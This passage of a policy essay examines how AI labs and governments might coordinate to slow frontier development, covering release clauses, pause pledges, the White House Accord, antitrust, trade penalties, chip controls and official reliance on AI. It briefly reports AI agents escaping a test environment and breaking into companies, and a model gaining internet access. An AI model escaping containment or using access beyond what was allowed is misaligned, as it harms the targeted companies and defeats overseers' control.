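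Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger point without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own protections because doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did and made any delay depend on Anthropic being ahead of them.

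Google DeepMind states that its protections work for society only if all relevant organisations have similar ones. This statement does not by itself release the company from any commitment, but it is a reason to reconsider if rivals do less.

Suppose ten developers each have a clause that applies as soon as any rival is careless. One careless developer, however small, then releases the other nine from their promises, provided its system is as dangerous as theirs. They may still stay careful, since the clause permits weaker safeguards but doesn't require them. If each clause required two careless rivals, one careless developer would release nobody. If some clauses required one careless rival and others two, three or more, a single lapse could start a reverse cascade, in which developers that weaken their safeguards release others in turn.

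A developer that measures only what it adds to the risk can truthfully call its contribution small even when the total risk is large. If ten careless developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 percent. The argument for a release clause is stronger when attackers need only one unprotected model, because a second one then adds little risk. A developer that uses the clause should therefore have to show which kind of harm it is dealing with.

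OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless rival limits how far it can lower its own safeguards. If the rival's safeguards score 40 out of 100, OpenAI's must score above 40. A promise only to keep safeguards "comparable" would be much weaker. If the first developer scored 100, and each one after it settled 10 percent below the last and called that comparable, the tenth would score 39.

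A release clause can also discourage carelessness. In the original two-developer table, a developer that drops the standard gets 4 instead of 3 until its rival drops it too, and 1 after that. If the rival can respond quickly, the developer loses more than it gains. This deterrent is weaker among ten developers than between two.

### The offer and the letter

In June 2026, Anthropic made a public offer in the form of a threshold pledge. Quartz (2026) reported that a post by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a way to slow or pause frontier development together. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

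The offer did not say how many developers had to join or how they would prove that they had stopped. Even if every company had made the same offer, they could all have kept their promises either by pausing or by carrying on while they waited for the others. An assurance contract avoids this by having someone count the promises and announce when they take effect.

The campaign grew after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

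The table compares the letter with three later steps.

| Step in 2026 | Who it covers | Does it depend on rivals? | Who checks | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Employees who signed | No, and signing requires no action | Nobody | OpenAI helped shape the wording |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, September | Anthropic | No | The evaluators | OpenAI made the same promise that day |
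| OpenAI's pauses, July to October | OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Other company heads backed a slower pace but did not announce pauses in their replies to Amodei |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | No | Auditors that each company hires | Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign |

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom were anonymous. Almost a quarter withheld their names even though their bosses had signed the letter. The other 867 are already public, so they could lead a stronger pledge, but the letter doesn't show how many of them would stop work.

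The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's statement placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps on 12 September. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

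Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The order of the steps makes sense for conditional promises, because a company that agrees to slow down if a rival does cannot safely do so unless someone can confirm that the rival has slowed down. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used that time to make their systems safer.

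Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Only Altman matched Anthropic's promise in his reply. Hassabis pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft announced a code of conduct for his company's models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies that didn't want to build superintelligence could simply agree not to.

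The US and Chinese governments, which mattered most to the third step, were less welcoming. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### OpenAI pauses alone

OpenAI did pause without waiting for its rivals. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to stop training its models. By mid-September, it had paused GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before a limited release. Its largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold while it added safeguards. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

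These pauses show that a company can sometimes pause on its own despite competition. But they are weak evidence that companies will hold back for everyone's benefit. They followed failures at OpenAI, which gave the company its own reasons to stop, including the risk of another embarrassing break-in. They were also short, and a company that can absorb a two-week delay may be unable to absorb a year-long one.

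### Six companies and their auditors

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It calls for four layers of control over advanced models:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
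3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and mostly describes what companies "should" do, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore meet its promise by hiring a lenient auditor and choosing easy tests.

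The White House added dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

None of this depends on whether the other five comply, so one company's failure would not formally release the rest. A company that leaves also faces no penalty. The accord does not cover every AI developer. No Chinese developer takes part, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Nadella and Jeff Bezos among the guests who did not sign. Both Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models. Nvidia signed, but its main business is selling chips.

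Promises of outside checks spread quickly. Anthropic made one on 12 September, OpenAI followed within hours, and six companies had endorsed some version by the end of the month. Each promise may have encouraged the next, but the White House was also pressing for an agreement weeks before an election in which AI safety had become an issue. The promises also became weaker as they spread. An auditor who tests a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day.

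Amodei believes that one company's good practices can lead others to follow without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and it applies best to practices that attract staff without delaying products. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for laws requiring outside evaluators and limiting the speed of progress.

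### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Companies that agree to pause together may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court might put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

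Safety might not be a good defence even if a court did consider the reasons for an agreement. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. A court might be more lenient about AI, since much of the harm would fall on people who weren't customers, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

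The risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause similar work. They described four versions of this scheme, and Felstead assesses how each would fare.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
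| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | High |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower than a direct agreement, but still substantial |
| The law requires the pause | Largely removed |

The notices, inspections and penalties that would make a joint pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. A threshold pledge among companies has the same problem because it is meant to turn separate promises into a joint one. A company can write a release clause by itself, however, so the law may be harder on a joint promise to raise standards than on a company's own policy that allows it to lower them.

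Altman answered that companies could start without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Altman is right about evaluators and audits, which OpenAI and others have promised without an exemption, but neither requires competitors to limit their output together. Felstead opposes a general exemption and suggests narrow guidance from the federal competition authorities, or a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger points.

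### Do pledges protect the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere called the leading companies' plans a cartel.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. A start-up could not pay that much, although a smaller company with fewer models would presumably need less evaluation.

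The same article quotes Amodei arguing for regulation of every US frontier company because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. His argument answers the complaint that careful companies would lose out, but not the complaint about who writes the rules. A better answer is to limit the rules to companies whose systems could cause the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a firm far below the safety level creates no danger by racing.

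Rules that impose a fixed cost, such as a permanent team of evaluators, burden small companies most, while a limit on how fast the most capable models can advance restrains the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. Critics have more reason to be suspicious of a company that supports only the first kind of rule, but Amodei has proposed both.

### Pausing in front and pausing from behind

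Another objection is that if the leader pauses, a less careful company takes its place. Anthropic made this point in its June post, writing that a pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the missing public process. The risk depends on how long the pause lasts. In December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one, so a two-week pause by the leader would not by itself have put an open-weight developer in front, though a six-month pause might have.

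The leader can also pause only some of its work. One example of slowing down in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* is halting one category of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. A company that stopped letting AI design its successors but kept improving other products would lose less ground than one that stopped everything.

A company that is behind may have a better reason to pause than the leader. Suppose a leader and a follower are racing to build a superintelligent system. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1, and the follower gets 0.4 if it loses. If there is a disaster, both get 0. The risk of disaster is 30 percent if both race, but 10 percent if the follower pauses, because the leader can then take more time over safety.

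If the follower has no chance of winning, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to it and pausing is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. It does better by pausing. The leader also gains by slowing down in response, because its own expected payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If the follower has a chance *q* of winning by racing, it should pause as long as

0.7 × (*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)) < 0.36,

which means that *q* must be below about 19 percent. The result depends heavily on how the follower feels about the leader. If it values the leader's safe victory at only 0.1, *q* must be below about 3 percent.

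The leader must be able to see that the follower has stopped, and to resume in time if the follower resumes. If there are several followers, one that keeps racing close behind can stop the leader from slowing down, even if the others pause. The example also assumes that the follower earns nothing from continuing unless it wins, but real companies can make a lot of money in second place. And if AI progress jumps, a follower that looks too far behind to win may still catch up.

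Developers that are behind give up less in a slowdown than in a pause. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a delay of a few weeks might hurt the top Chinese companies less than it would hurt a leading American one, especially if they could still catch up. It compares this with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the Soviet Union could accept a freeze that preserved a small American advantage because it might have lost badly in an unlimited race.

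## Using market access and chip supply to bring in outsiders

Outsiders have little reason to join a treaty or pledge if they lose nothing by refusing. A coalition can give them a reason by declining to buy their products or to sell them something they need, so fewer countries have to be willing at the start.

In the ten-country free-riding example, a country that joins the treaty and restrains its AI developers ends up 3 worse off than if it had stayed out and the treaty had continued without it. Suppose members also restrict trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 1 for every member that does so. With two members, an outsider loses 2, which is less than the 3 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. Once there are four members, it loses 4 by staying out, so it gains 1 by joining. Each new member increases the penalty for the remaining outsiders, and the group grows to all ten. Without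 the penalty, a fifth country would lose 3 by joining, so the group would not grow beyond four.

This depends on outsiders needing the members' trade. If an outsider lost only 0.3 per member, nine members could impose a loss of just 2.7, and the last country would still stay out. Companies must also be unable to escape the rule by moving. A developer that can relocate outside the coalition and keep selling to members loses nothing under the rule. Finally, the penalty must do little harm to the members, because an outsider can ignore a threat that would hurt the members more than it hurts the outsider.

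### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances met these conditions unusually well. It mainly controlled CFCs, which were in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and which factories used to clean electronics. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. A ban on exports to non-members followed in 1993. Article 4 originally applied this ban only to developing-country members, but later amendments extended it to all members. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

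The treaty exempts any non-member that follows its limits and supplies data to prove it, under UNEP's *Article 4*. A country can therefore avoid the penalty by complying, even if it never joins.

South Korea is the OECD's main example of a country that the bans influenced. It made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. The following year, members gave up on that ban because traces of the chemicals in such goods were undetectable or very expensive to detect. The threat of a ban may still have helped to bring in South Korea, an important producer.

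Penalties alone did not bring in every country. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China, which had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, said they would join only if they received enough money to adapt. The members created a fund with $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover those two countries. The OECD concluded that it was impossible to separate the effects of the money and the trade bans. In its account, the fund brought in India and China, and the shrinking market outside the treaty then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else.

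Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The treaty had 163 members by 1997, and every country had joined by 2009. In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, the economist Ulrich Wagner used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced each other. Barrett and Dannenberg report that he found early ratification by some countries led others to ratify because of the trade restrictions.

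The bans also discouraged companies from relocating. A company that moved its CFC production to a non-member could not export back to members, and the OECD found very few cases of companies moving to escape the controls. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited only some countries' emissions and had no trade penalty, did push some emissions elsewhere, according to research that Barrett and Dannenberg cite.

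However, the Montreal members had an easier task than an AI coalition would. Substitutes for CFCs arrived sooner and cost less than industry had predicted. Members were also giving up CFCs themselves, so they lost little by refusing to import them. Even so, smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the controlled chemicals a year in the 1990s.

### When outsiders retaliate

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax carbon and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. His analysis assumed that outsiders would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that nobody would believe such a promise, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs only when they expect retaliation.

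The table shows what happens in the ten-country example if each outsider imposes the same restrictions on members, so that every member loses 1 for each country outside.

| Countries already in | Gain from joining, no penalty | Gain with a penalty | Gain with a penalty and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −12 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
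| 9 | −3 | 6 | 6 |

Retaliation doubles the tipping point from three countries to six. Without it, four determined countries could have brought in everyone else. With it, they each gain 3 from their restraint and lose 6 in trade, so they would have done better with no agreement.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the number of other countries that must join before joining breaks even is

(*N* − 1)/2 + *g*/(2*v*),

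where *N* is the number of countries, *g* is what a country gains by free-riding and *v* is the value of free trade with one other country instead of a trade war. With retaliation, the tipping point is therefore always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not does better by staying out. And if a trade war with every other country would cost less than free-riding gains, no level of participation makes joining worthwhile.

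They tested the version with retaliation on 400 German students in 80 groups of five. In one game, trade continued whatever anyone did, and a student always gained 3 tokens by not contributing to the common good. In a second, linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost their trade with each other. Each trading relationship was worth 3 tokens in half of the groups and 1 in the other half. When it was worth 3, a student in the linked game earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did, but when it was worth 1, all four had to contribute. With trade worth 1, everyone got 14 tokens a round if all five contributed and 9 if nobody did. If three contributed, they got 8 each and the other two got 12 each.

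The groups played five rounds without the link, then voted four times on whether to adopt it, playing five more rounds after each vote. In half of the groups, a single vote in favour imposed the linked game, and everyone remained free to contribute or not. In the other half, the linked game took effect only if the votes in favour reached the tipping point of three or four of the five students, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute.

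| How groups adopted the link | Value of each trading relationship | Groups with the link after the first vote | After the last vote | Contribution rate in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 3 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Binding agreement | 3 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| One vote | 1 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Binding agreement | 1 | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups that ended without the link contributed between 17 and 36 percent of the time, so linking could help a great deal. But when one student's vote could impose the link and trade was worth little, fewer than half of the groups cooperated. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed under the one-vote rule kept failing or abandoned the link. Groups that needed a binding agreement were slower to start but seldom failed once they had started.

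In a further version, the same majority had to vote for the link, but voting for it didn't commit anyone to contribute. This version did no better than the one-vote rule, so the binding promise made the difference. However, software enforced that promise, and governments have no such software. The students also had identical positions in the game, and nobody told them it was about trade. The experiment shows how people handle this pattern of payoffs, but real trade disputes may have different payoffs.

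A participation clause works better when members can also penalise outsiders. Under pure free-riding, a treaty attracts no more members than its clause requires. In the example with retaliation, an eighth country gains 2 by joining, so a clause that requires seven members can bring in all ten countries.

### Selling AI in a stricter market

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, along with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety measures. AI companies would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). These countries have many customers but little computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at about 5 percent, compared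 with 75 percent for the United States.

This would work only if the coalition's market is worth more to a company than the standard costs it. Suppose a developer makes €10 billion a year in profit, €3 billion of it in the coalition's countries, and the standard applies to everything the company does. If complying costs €2 billion a year, the company follows the standard everywhere, because leaving would lose it €3 billion. If complying costs €4 billion, it leaves. To impose the standard, the coalition's countries must account for more than 20 percent of the company's profit in the first case and more than 40 percent in the second.

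A company can also make a separate version for the stricter market. If that costs only €0.5 billion, it will do so and change nothing for its other customers. This is easy when the rule concerns a feature that the company can switch off in one region, but a company that trains one model for the whole world can't follow a training rule only for its European customers. Rules on training and security are therefore more likely to spread abroad, but also more likely to drive companies out of the stricter market. A rule on testing before release falls in between, because a company could release a model elsewhere while it waits for approval in the coalition's countries.

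Barrett and Dannenberg note that an agreement on oil pollution led to the adoption of a strict new standard for tankers, partly because coastal states had reason to keep tankers that didn't meet it out of their ports. A tanker has only one design but calls at many ports, so the rules at some ports can affect how it is built.

AI companies have sometimes withheld products from the EU over its regulation, or threatened to. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024, Meta declined to release a model in the EU that could process images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Chatham House finds that the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to become global ones, has not yet appeared in AI. Many governments that might have copied the EU have turned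 away from strict rules or sought deals with the United States or China. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code is not binding.

Chatham House also says these countries worry about losing access to advanced AI, which weakens any threat they make. The Montreal members could refuse to import a chemical they were already giving up, but a country with no leading AI developer that blocked foreign models would deny its own businesses a tool that foreign competitors use. An AI company might therefore wait for the coalition to give way, especially if coalition members could not buy a similar model from a company that followed the rules.

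### A standards body that certifies countries

Trager (2026), who heads international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in December, he proposes an international body that would assess governments instead of companies. Members would write safety standards into their own laws. The body would certify countries whose rules met the standards and identify those whose rules did not, and members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The proposal builds on one by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), under which countries might also have had to impose such import and export limits to be certified.

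Trager's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It publicly lists countries with poor controls rather than inspecting banks, and its members require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a risky client may face billions in fines or lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in blacklisted countries.

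Trager argues that an AI body could start within months and that its members would have plenty to withhold. The Netherlands could refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips, Germany could block exports of precision optics, and South Korea could withhold memory. Japan and Taiwan could hold back materials for making chips. Together these countries have far more leverage over chip production than their share of computing power suggests. They could even put pressure on the United States, though their own companies would lose sales and Washington could retaliate.

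Trager also suggests that members refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries. This resembles the Montreal plan to ban goods made with CFCs, and it could fail for the same reason, since a program written by an untested model may look just like one written by a tested model. Controlling access to the model itself is much easier.

Another weakness of the proposal is that the body could easily confirm that a government has passed a law requiring companies to report incidents, but would find it harder to confirm that companies do report them. Trager would use data from the firms that supply computing power, along with information that leading developers agreed to share. This would reveal an unreported training run more easily than a careless safety test.

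He thinks that Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. But the Trump administration has rejected this kind of body on principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally, as quoted in Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*. The United States was also an early member of both precedents, the Financial Action Task Force and the Montreal Protocol, so a group that started without it would be trying something harder.

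### Chips as leverage

The US government has tried to use chips as a bargaining tool. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 capped the number of advanced chips that companies could export to most countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) describe it as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

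The US has since both loosened and tightened its limits on chip sales and technology to China. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, personally lobbied Trump to lift a ban on sales there, arguing that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep". In December 2025, Trump announced that companies could sell some advanced chips to China, but his administration tightened its restrictions on chip technology again in November 2026.

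Huang raises a real difficulty. Suppose a country uses a million AI chips a year and makes 200,000 itself. If every 100,000 missing chips reduces its payoff by 0.5, it loses 4 from a cut-off, which is more than the 3 it gains by staying outside an agreement. Once it makes 700,000 chips itself, it loses only 1.5, and the threat no longer works. The threat also gives the country a reason to build factories sooner. Continued sales might keep it dependent for longer, but they would also supply the computing power that worries the coalition.

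Chip controls can give a coalition time, but how much depends on how fast the outsider can expand its own chip production. The coalition would do best to use its leverage early, to obtain measures that will last after the leverage fades, such as inspections or secure processors that can report how each chip is used.

The outsider also needs a way to get the controls lifted. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, US efforts aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. If the controls would stay in place however carefully Chinese developers tested their models, they give China no reason to adopt an oversight standard. They may still delay a dangerous system, but that would not bring China into an agreement.

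### Governments that compete by deregulating

While some governments consider penalties for weak oversight, others are weakening their own rules to attract or keep AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safeguards to win the AI race. In the United States, Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies and then told officials to change policies that might hold AI back. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". The House of Representatives also passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the ban did not become law.

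The EU has also shifted from safety towards competitiveness, which Chatham House attributes to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and a desire for growth. France and Germany had already lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the large models on which other products are built. The EU has postponed many of the Act's "high-risk" duties by 16 months. But the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for the dangers of frontier AI, began to apply in August 2025.

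Abiri argues that deregulation fails even as a national strategy. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that drops a safeguard gains only a brief lead. He also argues that well-designed rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation makes cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely, which also harms the deregulating country.

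His first point is weaker if a brief lead is enough to win a decisive prize, as in many of the race models. On the second, he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI. But if he is right on both, governments are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They would gain by keeping their safeguards whatever their rivals did, and good evidence might persuade them to keep them without any trade penalty.

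Rules that depend on where a company sells its products make deregulation less tempting. The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put their models on the EU market, so a company can't avoid it by moving from Paris to Texas. Moving can still help it avoid rules that apply only to work done within a country, such as limits on training. A coalition that wants to control training would have to require companies to disclose how they trained a model before selling it, or control the supply of chips.

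### The risk of two blocs

The United States is no longer the only country that can cut off something others need. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products require. China could therefore answer an AI trade penalty with one of its own, and countries that trade with both sides would have to weigh one penalty against the other.

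In the table's example, suppose five countries have joined and a sixth is deciding. If it joins, it gains 5 from restored trade with the members but loses 4 in trade with the remaining outsiders and 3 from restraint, so it is better off by 2 if it stays outside. If enough countries face the same choice, penalties meant to bring everyone into one agreement could leave the world divided between members and outsiders.

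China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it announced with 38 countries in 2026 and which is meant to help developing countries adopt AI (Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*). Another edition of the same commentary, in the Bangladeshi newspaper *Prothom Alo*, cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing to press its partners to choose a side. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment to refuse to choose, particularly if Chinese AI models are cheaper and Washington offers no alternative.

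A coalition can reduce this danger by applying the same test to every country, including its own members. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) argues that an AI framework cannot be presented as an alliance against China and must give developing countries a voice. The Montreal Protocol applied a common test by exempting non-members that followed its limits, and Trager's certificates could do the same if China could earn one. Money might matter as much as fair rules. India and China joined the ozone treaty after its members agreed to pay for the change, and a developing country might accept AI testing more readily if members shared their laboratories or gave it access to computing power.

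## AI in policymaking and treaty negotiation

Governments regulate AI developers, but they also use AI to summarise evidence, draft policies and choose military targets. A government that relies on AI needs its own oversight standard, and competition with rivals could create pressure to lower that standard, just as it does among companies. AI might also help governments reach agreements and check that others are keeping them.

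### When human review becomes a disadvantage

Suppose an AI system gives a ministry wrong advice 5 percent of the time, and acting on wrong advice costs the ministry 50. An official who reviews the advice catches 80 percent of the mistakes, so each review saves 2 on average. If the official's time costs 1, the review leaves the ministry 1 better off.

Now suppose a rival government faces the same decision. If only one of the two skips the review, it acts sooner and gains *g* at the other's expense. The table shows one government's payoff compared with what it gets if both skip the review.

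| | Rival reviews | Rival skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| **Government reviews** | 1 | 1 − *g* |
| **Government skips the review** | *g* | 0 |

Suppose the review is worth 1 to each government and acting first is worth *g*. If *g* is 1.5, each government does better by skipping the review whatever its rival does, so both skip it and get 0 instead of 1. If *g* is 0.5, each does better by reviewing whatever its rival does. Governments therefore race to drop the review only when acting first is worth more than the review itself.

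An office that assesses benefit claims gains nothing by deciding faster than its counterpart abroad, so foreign competition gives it no reason to stop checking. But acting first can matter a great deal to an air force trying to destroy a missile launcher before it fires.

More accurate AI can make the review harder to keep. When the advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, a speed advantage of 0.8 is too small to start a race. At 4 percent, the review leaves the ministry only 0.6 better off, so the same speed advantage is enough. At 2 percent, the review leaves the ministry worse off, and the ministry should drop it even without a rival. So a government that checks its AI less isn't always in a race to the bottom.

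### How officials use AI and how well they check it

A Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 people in ten countries found that more than 70 percent of public servants use AI, but only 18 percent think governments use it effectively (ITIF, *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, 2026). *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports that 63 percent of 2,067 UK civil service managers and professionals surveyed had used AI. Among those who had come across it at work, 75 percent mentioned processing documents and 55 percent mentioned help with writing. In New Zealand, the number of government uses of AI more than doubled for the second year in a row, and policy work was among the most common areas, according to Digital.govt.nz.

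Outsiders can rarely see how much AI influences a decision. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. But his ministry told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* also describes small tests with the kinds of requests officials might make. In one, changing only which German politician would receive a briefing reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Other changes of this kind had no such effect.

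An official who checks only for false statements would miss this problem, and some officials have missed false statements too. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The EU's cybersecurity agency admitted that two of its reports cited sources invented by AI. Researchers found errors in 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of those reports.

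Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, recounts how two staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, then used its answers as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May. The staff may not have simply over-relied on ChatGPT, because they chose the question and may have been happy with crude answers.

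Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Its strength varies with the task, the design of the system and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment on military judgment that compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer.

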